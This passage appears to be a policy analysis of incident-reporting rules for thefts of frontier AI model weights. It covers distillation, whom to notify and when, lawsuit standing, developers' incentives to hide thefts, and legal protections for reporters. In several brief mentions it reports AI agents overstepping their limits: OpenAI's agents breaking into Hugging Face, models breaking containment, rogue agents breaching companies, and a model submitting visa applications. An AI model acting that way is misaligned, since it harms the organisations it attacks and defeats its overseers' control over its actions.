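Experience with the health rule gives more support to the complaint about vagueness. In March 2016, more than six years after the rule took effect, a writer for DataBreaches.net asked people at a health privacy conference whether hospitals had to report ransomware attacks that locked files but left no evidence of copying. Their answers varied (*When do covered entities need to report ransomware incidents to HHS*, 2016). Many in the industry hadn't regarded such attacks as breaches, according to ArentFox Schiff's *OCR’s HIPAA Guidance on Ransomware Expands Traditional Interpretation of ‘Breach’*. HHS settled the question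 with its ransomware guidance later that year.

Vague terms can cause years of inconsistent reporting, but a regulator can clear up much of the confusion with a few pages of examples. It helps if the underlying rule is binding. In Europe, the Commission's guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding and think it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in at all. OpenAI did report it, but the EU's AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Arnold and Llerena want legislators to let an agency refine the definitions by regulation, which would avoid this uncertainty. The Forum itself asks for definitions tied to concrete thresholds, and unauthorised access to a covered model's weights is a more concrete threshold than most.

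The objection that mandatory reporting would discourage voluntary sharing is plausible. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information on threats and vulnerabilities, and their lawyers would become more cautious if mentioning an attack there could create a duty to report it. Experience with the health rule doesn't show whether the objection is right, because that rule has never collected near misses. A rule for model weights could reduce the problem by making the duty depend only on the event, not on whether the company has discussed it with anyone. Companies could then keep minor warnings in the voluntary channel, and the mandatory log would contain only credible attempts on the weights.

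Reports that seem needless at first can also be useful. In 2022 an ambulance service in Oklahoma reported that ransomware had encrypted files on 14,273 patients. OCR found that the service had never properly analyzed its security risks, and the service later paid $90,000, according to Nixon Peabody's *OCR emphasizes HIPAA security compliance* (2024). OCR didn't need proof that a patient had come to harm to make that finding. Similarly, a developer's report of an intruder who took nothing could lead a regulator to a weakness that the next intruder would have used.

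### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers, is the hardest case to classify. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the White House accused groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts for this on an industrial scale. After the NSA and two other agencies issued their warning about six Chinese companies in September, eSecurity Planet reported China's commerce ministry as replying that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is neutral and widely used. The American agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to the fake accounts and efforts to get around developers' controls.

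The presumption of breach is a poor fit for copying a model through its answers. It starts from unauthorised access to a particular file, and this kind of copying doesn't involve access to the weights file. The developer's own servers send out every answer, usually to an account that looks like a customer's. It is also hard to say when the copying begins or is complete.

Anthropic said in February that three of the companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without copying anything. Large business customers can produce some of the same warning signs, as eSecurity Planet notes, so volume alone doesn't prove bad intent. If developers had to presume that every heavy user was copying their models, their reports would mostly be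 about ordinary customers.

Brown and colleagues note that distilled models also typically perform significantly worse than the original. They cite research that recovered the exact final layer of a model through ordinary queries, so the line between distillation and weight theft isn't perfectly clear. A sensible rule would require the developer to report a weight theft, whatever the method, if the copier obtains enough of the model's actual weights to run or substantially reproduce it. A single layer would fall well short of that threshold.

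Distillation campaigns below that line could go in the periodic log if the developer has evidence of deception, such as fraudulent accounts or repeated attempts to get around a block. The agencies' advisory already asks developers to share such evidence with one another and with the companies whose networks carry the traffic. These campaigns can run for many months, so a regulator would lose little by hearing about them quarterly, but it would want to know about a stolen copy of the weights within days.

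## Whom to tell when there is no list of victims

In early October 2026 Fireworks AI, a startup that runs AI models for other companies, disclosed that someone had used its internal credentials to enter customers' accounts. According to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026), Uber, one of those customers, filed notices with several state attorneys general and offered affected drivers free credit monitoring. The article reports at least 7,870 affected people in three states. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that for a limited set of accounts the breach also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models".

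Uber could warn its drivers because the stolen files identified them. The Fireworks models did not identify anyone, so the only obvious people to notify were the customers who owned them. That probably did little harm, since Fireworks mostly helps companies use open models. The theft of a frontier model would put far more people at risk, and the stolen weights still would not identify them.

Without a list of victims, whoever writes a reporting rule has to choose recipients by what they could do with the news and what harm telling them might cause. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, has the fullest list of possible responses. It deals with dangerous abilities that a developer discovers in its own model, but a theft calls for many of the same responses. It points out that defenders have time to prepare only while hostile groups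 either don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. A thief with the weights has both the knowledge and the model. Other criminals may not know that a copy exists, so telling only a few people at first can still give defenders some time.

### Government agencies

Security and intelligence agencies can probably do the most in the first hours. If the weights are still leaving the network, a transfer that can take days or weeks because the files are so large, investigators may be able to block or seize the server receiving them. Agencies may also recognise the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. Later, agencies can watch for signs that the thief has sold or shared the copy.

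Ortega wants one agency to receive reports and coordinate the response, as happens in other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. On 11 September 2001 the aviation authority closed US airspace within about an hour of the first crash. These precedents support fast reporting, but an agency could achieve less after a weight theft because it can't recall a file that somebody has already copied.

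If a developer reports a theft only to the security agencies, other developers could remain exposed to the software flaw the thief used, because the agencies have reasons to keep quiet. They may want to watch the thief in secret, or to keep using the same flaw against foreign targets.

A civil regulator is slower and much less able to catch spies, but it can make companies fix problems. Ortega would let the agency investigate the cause of an incident and then require every relevant developer to improve its security. In Europe this role falls to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, adds that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should ease developers' legal worries a little.

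The regulator also has to be able to respond, and the Frontier Model Forum observes that an office that can receive reports can't necessarily act on them. Arnold and Llerena worry about reports sitting in a state agency with limited authority, and find it confusing that some state laws restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. They expect the federal government to take the lead on national security. A federal AI taskforce could help work out what a thief could do with the stolen model, although its published remit is research and testing. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it includes experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the NSA.

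### Other developers and their suppliers

Other developers need to know how the thief got in, because they may use the same software, cloud services or contractors. If the weakness is a known flaw with a patch, they could close it within hours. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an information-sharing agreement that covers threats of unauthorised access to models. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum says this sharing has led to concrete security improvements, though its brief gives no examples. The agreement doesn't cover developers outside the Forum, such as xAI. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data with other companies.

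*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a permanent centre for sharing such information under the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would contribute incident reports and technical details of new attacks, while agencies would provide profiles of attackers, unpublished software flaws and live alerts. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan ordered such a centre in 2025, but in February 2026 a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA could not give a completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

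Cloud companies could make the stolen model harder to use, because a thief who doesn't own enough chips to run it has to rent them. *Coordinated Disclosure* suggests that providers could refuse to host a dangerous model, or shut down a system that misbehaves. They would first have to recognise the stolen model. Comparing files would catch a careless thief, but changing a few of the weights would defeat an exact comparison. A hostile state with its own data centres would not be affected.

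Chip makers can do less, since they usually can't see what their customers run. They might be able to tell investigators about an unusual order, but there is little reason to tell them about a theft unless investigators have a specific question.

Telling suppliers early is risky if the attacker got in through one of them. Fireworks traced its second breach, on 24 October, to an outside cloud provider that hosts its machines. Investigators may want to find out whether an employee of the provider was involved before the developer notifies the provider. Several cloud companies also build competing models, so notifying them could reveal trade secrets.

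### Infrastructure operators and allied governments

Operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals are among the most likely targets if the stolen model is good at hacking. They can patch their systems, cut unnecessary connections to the internet and check that their backups work, but this takes weeks or months, and many are short of staff.

The developer can help, because it still has the model. *Coordinated Disclosure* suggests using a model's own hacking ability to find weaknesses in critical systems so that their owners can fix them. After a theft, the owners would need to fix these weaknesses before the thief exploits them. The developer should have some advantages over the thief, because it knows the model well and can work openly with the owners. If the danger is biological, companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders more strictly.

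The operators don't need to know about the theft, and there are far too many of them to keep it secret. A warning that names the flaws to fix and the kind of attack to expect would let them prepare nearly as well as if they knew. Without those details, a warning would mostly waste their time.

The existing channels for these warnings are voluntary and somewhat unsettled. CISA (2025) published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, which also covers how the agency uses what it receives. The Department of Homeland Security has set up a new forum for infrastructure companies, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new forum lacks the legal protections that let companies speak candidly in an earlier one.

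Allied governments face the same attacks, and they can protect their own infrastructure and look for the stolen copy in places that American agencies can't easily reach. *Coordinated Disclosure* mentions the Five Eyes intelligence partners as one route for warnings. Information can also flow the other way, since the European AI Office receives reports from American developers. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, suggests that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office may have mattered more than its public announcement. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU AI Act allows Europe to share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

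Telling more governments makes a leak more likely. Allies also have their own AI companies, so they should probably get an assessment of the danger but not a description of the developer's defences.

### A public that cannot protect itself

Public notice of a weight theft can seem pointless. Patients can freeze their credit files after a health data breach, although many don't. People who learn that a frontier model has been stolen can update their software and be wary of odd messages, but they should be doing that anyway.

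But the public includes voters, investors and legislators, who can put pressure on developers even if they can't protect themselves. The day after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported renewed calls for regulation and for different ways of testing frontier models. Representative Moran's bill on incident reporting was already a month old, but the announcement gave legislators a real case to argue about. In a 2024 interview quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure*, Representative Ted Lieu said that being scared of frontier models was not enough for him to legislate, and that he would "need to know what is the threat or the harm".

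Investors can ask whether a company that lost its weights is worth what they paid. Outside specialists can help explain what went wrong. Arnold and Llerena found their public analysis of the Hugging Face break-in invaluable, and note that many of the useful questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

These benefits can wait a few weeks, and an immediate announcement could do harm. It would alert the thief that the developer had noticed, and other criminals that there was a copy to buy. If the weakness had not yet been fixed, the announcement could also encourage more attempts. These reasons for delay become much weaker if the thief posts the weights online, and the developer should then tell everyone immediately.

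### An order for telling them

The table gives one possible order. The sources support telling most of these groups, but they mainly cover other kinds of incident. Most of the deadlines are inferred from what each group could do.

| Latest time after a reasonable suspicion of theft | Whom to tell | What comes from sources and what is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | One federal contact point, which alerts the security agencies and the civil regulator together | Ortega recommends 24 hours and a lead agency for incidents involving released models. Applying this to thefts is an inference. |
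| About 3 days | Cloud companies and contractors that hold copies or could block the thief, unless investigators object | *Coordinated Disclosure* lists what cloud companies could do. The timing is inferred. |
| About 1 week | Other frontier developers, with the method of attack | *AI Integrity* and the Frontier Model Forum favour sharing threat information. The timing is inferred. |
| About 2 weeks | Allied governments and infrastructure operators, with only the details they need | *Coordinated Disclosure* and Arnold and Llerena favour sharing with allies and vulnerable companies. The timing and the limits are inferred. |
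| 90 days, or sooner if developers have fixed the weakness | The public | Arnold and Llerena favour public information where appropriate. The timing is inferred. |

The first report can be very short. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice followed by a full account once the company has dealt with the incident, at least where fast reporting would interfere with the company's response. The government would normally notify everyone after the first row, so a developer in the middle of an emergency would not have to make dozens of calls. The government could also warn a particular group sooner if an attack on that group seemed imminent. The 90-day limit exists because agencies will often have some reason to wait longer. A senior official could extend it in writing, for a fixed period each time.

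Developers would need to arrange their contacts beforehand. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic and Google had promised to inform governments about certain dangerous capabilities, which is different from reporting a theft. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had a 24-hour protocol and named contacts at government agencies. American and European reporting duties have since taken effect, so these findings are partly out of date.

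### Losing the lawsuit as well as the letter

A letter to a patient is also useful to lawyers, because the patient learns from it that a breach happened and who was responsible, and it gives a court some evidence of both. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so they mostly rely on state law. Hospitals have to take even weak cases seriously. Baird Holm's *An Update as to Standing in Data Breach Class Actions* explains that many companies settle quickly to avoid the cost of discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

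After a weight theft, nobody could bring the equivalent case. Customers might sue for breach of contract, and shareholders might sue if the company had misled them about its security. But most of the people at risk would have no dealings with the developer, and federal courts would almost certainly dismiss their suits.

The main obstacle is *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a US Supreme Court decision. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had flagged people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their first and last names matched those on a government list. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of such a flag, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people. During the period covered by the case, TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, while the flags on the other 6,332 had stayed in its own files. A jury awarded the whole group more than $60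 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the 6,332 could not claim damages in federal court. The Constitution limits those courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete harm, and a risk that never materialised does not count. The Court compared their situation to that of a woman driving home ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue him if he hits her car, but not for endangering her if she gets home safely.

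An ordinary person after a weight theft would have an even weaker claim than those 6,332 people, since TransUnion at least had a file on each of them. The decision leaves a few openings, but none looks very promising:

- **Distress.** The Court did not decide whether the distress of knowing about a risk could count as a harm. Millions of people could claim to be worried about a stolen model, which is probably a reason for judges to be cautious.
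- **An injunction.** Someone facing an imminent and substantial risk can ask a court to prevent the harm. But an order to improve security would not bring back the weights, and few people could show that the thief was likely to attack them in particular.
- **A new right to sue.** Congress can't solve the problem just by giving everyone a right to damages. The Court's example was a resident of Hawaii suing over pollution in Maine. Even with a statute on their side, that person has suffered no harm and can't sue in federal court.

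Data breach victims have done somewhat better in some courts since then. Morrison Foerster's *No Injury, No Data Breach Claims* reports that two federal appeals courts consider whether the thief targeted the data, whether anyone has misused part of it, and whether it is sensitive enough to create a high risk of fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Elephant Insurance Faces Revived Class Suit Over License Hack* (2025) reports that in October 2025 another appeals court let people claim damages after criminals posted their driver's licence numbers on the dark web. That case settled before the Supreme Court could consider it, so the ruling stands and the appeals courts remain divided. These arguments all depend on a thief having the plaintiff's own information. Posting a model's weights online would be more dangerous than posting licence numbers, but it would reveal nothing private about most of the people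 it endangered.

State courts don't have to follow the federal rule on standing, but they may reach the same result. In 2025, the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim from a woman who had received a breach letter and alleged that someone then applied for a loan in her name. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Navigating Standing Considerations* explains that she had not alleged that the application used her private information, and that the letter showed only an increased risk of harm.

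If somebody used the stolen model to shut down a hospital, the hospital would have a concrete loss, so *TransUnion* would not stop it from suing. But it would have to show that the attacker used the stolen copy and that the developer's conduct helped cause the damage. It would also need to know about the theft, which gives a developer with poor security another reason not to disclose it.

This leaves nearly all of the enforcement to governments. Under the health rule, OCR's investigations rarely end in a payment, though lawsuits against hospitals make up for some of that leniency. A developer would face little pressure from the public, so a regulator of weight thefts would have to be considerably stricter than OCR to have the same effect.

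### Who bears the loss

A hospital that loses patient records can keep treating people, and most of the harm falls on its patients. Without a legal duty to report breaches, it would have little reason to announce them and not enough reason to prevent them.

A developer loses sole control of a very expensive model when its weights are stolen, so it has a commercial reason to protect them that a hospital mostly lacks for its records. That reason is still too weak, because any attacks with the stolen model would harm outsiders, and the developer's home country could lose its lead over a rival state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to release models safely.

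As an illustration, suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion. A security measure that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 4% would save the developer an average of $20 million a year and everyone else $80 million. The measure is worth up to $100 million a year to society, but a developer that considers only its own losses would pay at most $20 million, so it would buy some security but less than is worthwhile for society.

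Now suppose the theft has happened. The developer has lost its $2 billion whether or not it reports. An early warning might let other people avoid a tenth of their losses, or $800 million, but reporting would cost the developer perhaps $50 million in lawyers, investigators and lost business. On these numbers the developer would not report the theft, even though it had been willing to spend money to prevent it.

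A penalty for silence changes this only if it is large enough given the chance of being caught. If that chance is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $250 million before reporting becomes cheaper. Fines under Moran's bill, at the daily maximum, would reach that figure after 125 days, but California's penalty is capped at $1 million. A developer may also be less likely to be caught than a hospital, where patients sometimes notice strange bills and ask questions. Nobody outside the developer would normally notice that its weights had been stolen.

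Governments can also make reporting more useful to the developer by responding with help identifying the attacker, finding other compromised systems and preparing for the next attempt. This would offset some of the burden of reporting. *AI Integrity* proposes a two-way exchange that would provide such help if the agencies actually share what they know.

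## Competitive secrecy and the incentive to stay silent

A report on stolen model weights can help competitors and attackers in ways that a hospital's breach report mostly can't, so developers have an extra reason to stay silent. A reporting rule has to make silence worse for developers, make reporting less harmful to them, or do both.

### What a report gives away

The most direct danger of reporting is a second theft. A useful report identifies the server, the account and the safeguard that failed, and anyone who obtains it before the developer fixes the weakness can try the same route. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 23 experts on reporting attacks against AI agents. The feedback included warnings that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting systems themselves. A government database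 of weight thefts would be an obvious target, since it would hold details of several companies' weaknesses in one place.

Even a short report can help a competitor. It may reveal that an unreleased model exists and how far its training has progressed. If the report states how much data left the network, a competitor can estimate the model's size.

Disclosing a theft may also alarm investors. Share prices have usually recovered quickly after ordinary data breaches, but a company that loses customer records can still sell the same products, whereas an AI developer's value depends largely on having a model that others don't. Nobody has measured how investors would react to the theft of a model, and that uncertainty gives a developer that is raising money good reason to stay silent.

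Legal risk gives companies another reason to stay silent. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which would be valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. Most of the people whom a stolen model endangers could not sue, but customers and shareholders might. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) also described the administration as embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

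A report may also lead to stricter security rules for the whole industry. The developer that reported would then have to follow the same rules as a competitor that had hidden a similar theft, but would bear the embarrassment alone.

### The OpenAI intrusion of 2023

In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about the company's technology. OpenAI did not announce the intrusion at the time, and the public learned of it in 2024 from the New York Times.

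A typical breach notification law would not have required an announcement unless the hacker had also taken personal data. The newer AI laws and bills would probably not have required one either, because their theft clauses cover model weights, not research ideas. Even under the broadest of these, a similar intrusion could stay secret unless the messages contained something like a password that brought the hacker close to the weights.

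The case is still informative about incentives. An intruder who reads engineers' conversations may learn where a company keeps its most valuable files and who can open them. A warning could have helped other developers with similar messaging systems, and a confidential one would have done OpenAI much less harm than a public announcement.

### Thefts that reach a courtroom

Some thefts of AI trade secrets have become public through court cases. In March 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with stealing secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. According to the indictment, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, and Google found those uploads only at the end of 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential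 material about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

Both cases show when a company is willing to disclose a theft, though neither was about a stolen copy of a frontier model's weights. Each had a named suspect whom an American court could reach. xAI also had something to gain from suing, because a judge could order Li not to use or share the files. A developer robbed by an unidentified hacker overseas has nobody to sue and little to gain from publicity. Court records will therefore overstate the share of thefts that employees commit and understate the share that foreign states commit.

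Criminal charges are also slow to come. Prosecutors charged Ding nearly two years after his first uploads, which was too late to warn anyone about the method.

### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a developer cares only about cost. It will report a theft if:

**chance of being caught × penalty for silence > cost of reporting**

In California, a weight theft becomes reportable only once it has caused death or injury, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer that kept quiet about such a theft would expect to pay at most $1 million, even if it were certain to be caught, so it would report only if reporting cost less than that. With a 20% chance of being caught, reporting would have to cost less than $200,000.

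A report that stays confidential might cost about that much in lawyers' and engineers' time. One that leads to a long investigation might cost $5 million, and one that becomes public might cost $50 million, mostly in lost business. These figures are invented, but even if the two larger ones were several times too high, California's penalty would still be too small to outweigh them.

A penalty that grows every day works much better. Under Representative Moran's bill, a developer that stayed silent for a year past the deadline could owe up to $730 million. Even if reporting the theft cost the developer $50 million, it would then be worth doing if the chance of being caught were above about 7%.

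The formula leaves out the bad publicity from a hidden theft coming to light, which is probably worse than the publicity from an honest report. Suppose the exposed cover-up costs the developer $100 million and the honest report costs $50 million. The developer would then do better to report once the chance of being caught passed 50%, even with no fine. Adding California's $1 million fine would lower that threshold to 49.5%. On these numbers, nearly all of the incentive to report comes from the fear of a scandal, and that incentive is strong enough only if a scandal is reasonably likely.

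Daily penalties can discourage developers from reporting a theft late. A new chief executive who discovers that a predecessor hid a theft for six months could face a penalty of roughly $365 million for reporting it. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of Moran's bill directs the Secretary of Commerce to consider any good-faith effort to comply when setting a penalty, but a guaranteed reduction for developers that come forward late would be more reassuring.

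The formula also treats a company as a single decision-maker, but in practice a few managers decide whether to report, and they can face penalties of their own. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief, helped conceal a 2016 breach affecting 57 million people. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony, and he received probation. Many executives would still fear a criminal conviction more than a fine their employer can afford, but Moran's bill provides only civil penalties.

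Developers sometimes report incidents when they have no clear duty to do so. For example, Anthropic told the State Department about its model's visa applications. But the department had the applications in its own systems and might have traced them to Anthropic. A weight theft is much less likely to be discovered that way.

### What employees and auditors change

According to GovAI, the public learned of recent AI incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and companies that rogue agents had breached. In a weight theft, the breached company is the developer, so there would be no separate victim to disclose it. Independent researchers would have little to observe until somebody used or sold the stolen weights.

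That leaves the developer's staff and anyone with a right to inspect its records. Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering a hidden theft. If 40 employees know about it, and each has an independent 1% chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Including outsiders, the chance that the theft comes to light is 36%. An audit with a 50% chance of finding the theft raises that to 68%.

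The table gives the penalty at which reporting and silence would cost the same, using the simple formula without the scandal.

| Who might expose the theft | Chance of being caught | Report costs $200,000 | Report costs $5 million | Report costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders only | 5% | $4 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Outsiders and employees | 36% | $550,000 | $14 million | $137 million |
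| Outsiders, employees and an audit | 68% | $290,000 | $7 million | $73 million |

California's $1 million penalty is enough in only two of the nine cases, both with a cheap report and employees who might speak up. Employees and audits together reduce the necessary penalty to about a fourteenth. Making the report cheaper can matter even more, since a report that costs $50 million requires a penalty 250 times as large as one that costs $200,000.

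The 33% chance that at least one of forty employees would talk is optimistic, because if they all believe that the legal department has dealt with the matter, they will all keep quiet. A developer could also reduce the chance to 5% by telling only five employees. A company that wanted to hide a theft would therefore keep its investigating team small, and might then investigate badly.

California's law protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, keeps their reports out of public records and also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. A worker at a cloud company could therefore tell the state about a theft that the developer had hidden. But the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review reports from the public, as it does those from developers. The injury condition also weakens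 the protection. If a theft has hurt nobody, the developer can hide it without violating a reporting duty, so an employee who reveals it can't claim to be exposing such a violation.

Moran's bill has no provisions for whistleblowers. It lets the Secretary of Commerce inspect records and compel testimony to check whether a developer has complied, but it doesn't require regular audits, so somebody would have to suspect a theft before the Secretary used those powers.

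An audit is also possible only if the records still exist. GovAI recommends that the rules specify the data that developers must preserve. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU law requires certain AI logs to be kept for at least six months, and warn that this period may end before anyone recognises a slow attack. Google took well over a year to find Ding's first uploads, so a six-month minimum would be much too short for weight thefts.

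### Protection for a developer that reports

HIPAA gives a hospital that reports a breach almost no protection, since OCR can use the report against it. The AI rules give those who report much more protection, though in different ways.

| | What the public sees | Whether officials can use the report against the company |
|---|---|---|
| Health rule | The organisation's name, and the size and type of a large breach | Yes |
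| California | An anonymised yearly summary | The reporting section doesn't prevent it |
| Moran's bill | Nothing | No, with exceptions |
| Task force recommendation | Not addressed in published accounts | Asks agencies for at least 12 months of flexibility |

California's rules mainly protect secrecy. The state's yearly summary must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The state can still pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. A developer worried about leaks would see each additional recipient as a further risk.

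Moran's bill goes further by exempting reports from federal, state and local disclosure laws and letting a developer keep its trade secret protection and legal privileges when it reports. Courts could not admit the report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case. No level of government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. These limits would still apply if the Commerce Department shared the information with the police or intelligence agencies. Ten congressional leaders and committee chairs would still hear of every report, within 48 hours if the danger were imminent or ongoing.

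The bill makes three exceptions to the limits on use:

- Agencies may use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
- The government may use it to enforce the reporting duty itself, for example against a developer that reported late.
- A developer remains liable for the underlying incident if somebody can prove the case with information obtained independently of the report.

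The White House task force's recommendation of November 2026 is less clear, because press accounts differ on whom it would protect. Newsroom America, summarising a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks, on the ground that existing security standards may be out of date. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, describes discussion of ways for critical infrastructure providers to report without fear of legal consequences. *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes the recommendation as relief for AI companies whose own models carry out attacks.

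The first two accounts are fairly consistent, and the recommendation seems more likely to mean relief for the victims of attacks. A developer robbed by a dishonest employee therefore probably would not benefit. Leniency from federal agencies also would not stop a shareholder or a state attorney general from suing. The recommendation is much gentler than the task force's warning to developers, which Stan reported in October.

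The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability for sharing information about digital threats and for some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping laws. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that a stopgap measure keeps these protections in force only until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want them extended to 2035. If they lapse, a developer's lawyers would have another reason to advise against warning competitors about an attack.

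### Whether protection buys candour

The argument for legal protection is that if a report can be used in court, lawyers will write it to disclose as little as the law allows, and it will be of little use. GovAI recommends pilot safe harbours, which would shield developers from some legal consequences in return for early and candid reports.

Aviation offers a somewhat encouraging example of leniency for self-reporting. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed the report within ten days. But a pilot who flew at the wrong altitude has much less at stake than a company whose main asset has been stolen, and air traffic controllers may have noticed the mistake anyway. We therefore can't infer from the reporting system's success how candid AI developers would be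 if offered similar leniency.

The case against protection is that it can excuse the carelessness that allowed the theft. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the privacy group EPIC, opposed a Senate proposal to limit technology firms' liability and states' power to act against them, arguing that threats to data security and the rapid spread of AI make this a bad time for such limits. This objection applies with some force to Moran's bill.

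Suppose a developer protects its weights with only a single reused password, the weights are stolen, and the developer reports the theft on time. The report describes the lapse, but no regulator may use it to bring an enforcement action. An agency could try to prove the same facts independently, perhaps from server logs, which the developer did not create solely for the report. The developer would argue that the agency knew which logs to request only because of the report. A court might or might not accept that argument, and few agencies would want to litigate it.

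It is also unclear whether the Commerce Department could order this developer to improve its passwords. The bill forbids using a report to "regulate" the developer but allows using it to prevent a risk to public safety, and an order to fix the weakness would arguably do both. The bill should state explicitly whether officials may order a developer to fix security weaknesses that it reports.

A narrower protection would keep most of the candour with fewer drawbacks. The law could bar courts and agencies from using the report itself as evidence but let them follow up the facts in it. Protection could also depend on the developer reporting truthfully and on time, and fixing the weakness by an agreed date. GovAI separately recommends requiring developers to make plans to fix failures and having someone check that the plans are carried out. Developers would be somewhat less candid than under Moran's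 arrangement, because a report could still lead an investigator to damaging evidence. But the regulator could act on what it learned, which is the main reason for collecting reports.

### Who should see the list

The health portal publishes the names of breached organizations soon after their reports arrive. A similar list of weight thefts would put the most pressure on developers, but it would also make reporting as damaging to them as possible and might alert attackers before the developer had fixed the weakness. Early news would also help the public less after a weight theft than it helps patients after a health breach.

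Publishing the developer's name after a delay keeps most of the pressure while removing much of the danger. The entry could give the developer, the model, the dates, whether the thief got a usable copy, and the general cause. It should always include an explanation, which entries on the health portal often lack. The delay would be less useful to listed companies, because the Securities and Exchange Commission's four-day rule lets them wait only if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

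California's anonymised summaries may not conceal the victim of a theft, because there are so few frontier developers. If a year's summary mentioned one stolen model, journalists would ask every developer whether it was theirs. Developers that had not lost a model would have good reason to say so, and a refusal to comment would soon identify the victim. Totals work better for attempted thefts, which should be more numerous and less embarrassing.

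Companies have the least to lose from reporting when reports are completely confidential, but outsiders then can't tell whether the regulator acted. An independent investigation would partly solve this. GovAI wants one after any sufficiently serious incident or near miss, but the EU's rules do not require this. After the Hugging Face break-in, voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but GovAI found that their limited scope left important questions open. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's proposal for a federal board that would investigate AI-driven attacks and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI. Such a board could also investigate weight thefts if its remit included attacks on developers as well as attacks by their models.

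For a confirmed theft, the best arrangement is probably a confidential first report, an outside investigation, and a public entry naming the developer after about 90 days. Attempted thefts could appear as yearly totals. A developer would know from the start that it would be named, so in the earlier example, the cost of reporting would be closer to $50 million than to $200,000. Penalties on California's scale would be far too small to outweigh that cost, and even much larger ones would depend on audits or employees willing to come forward.
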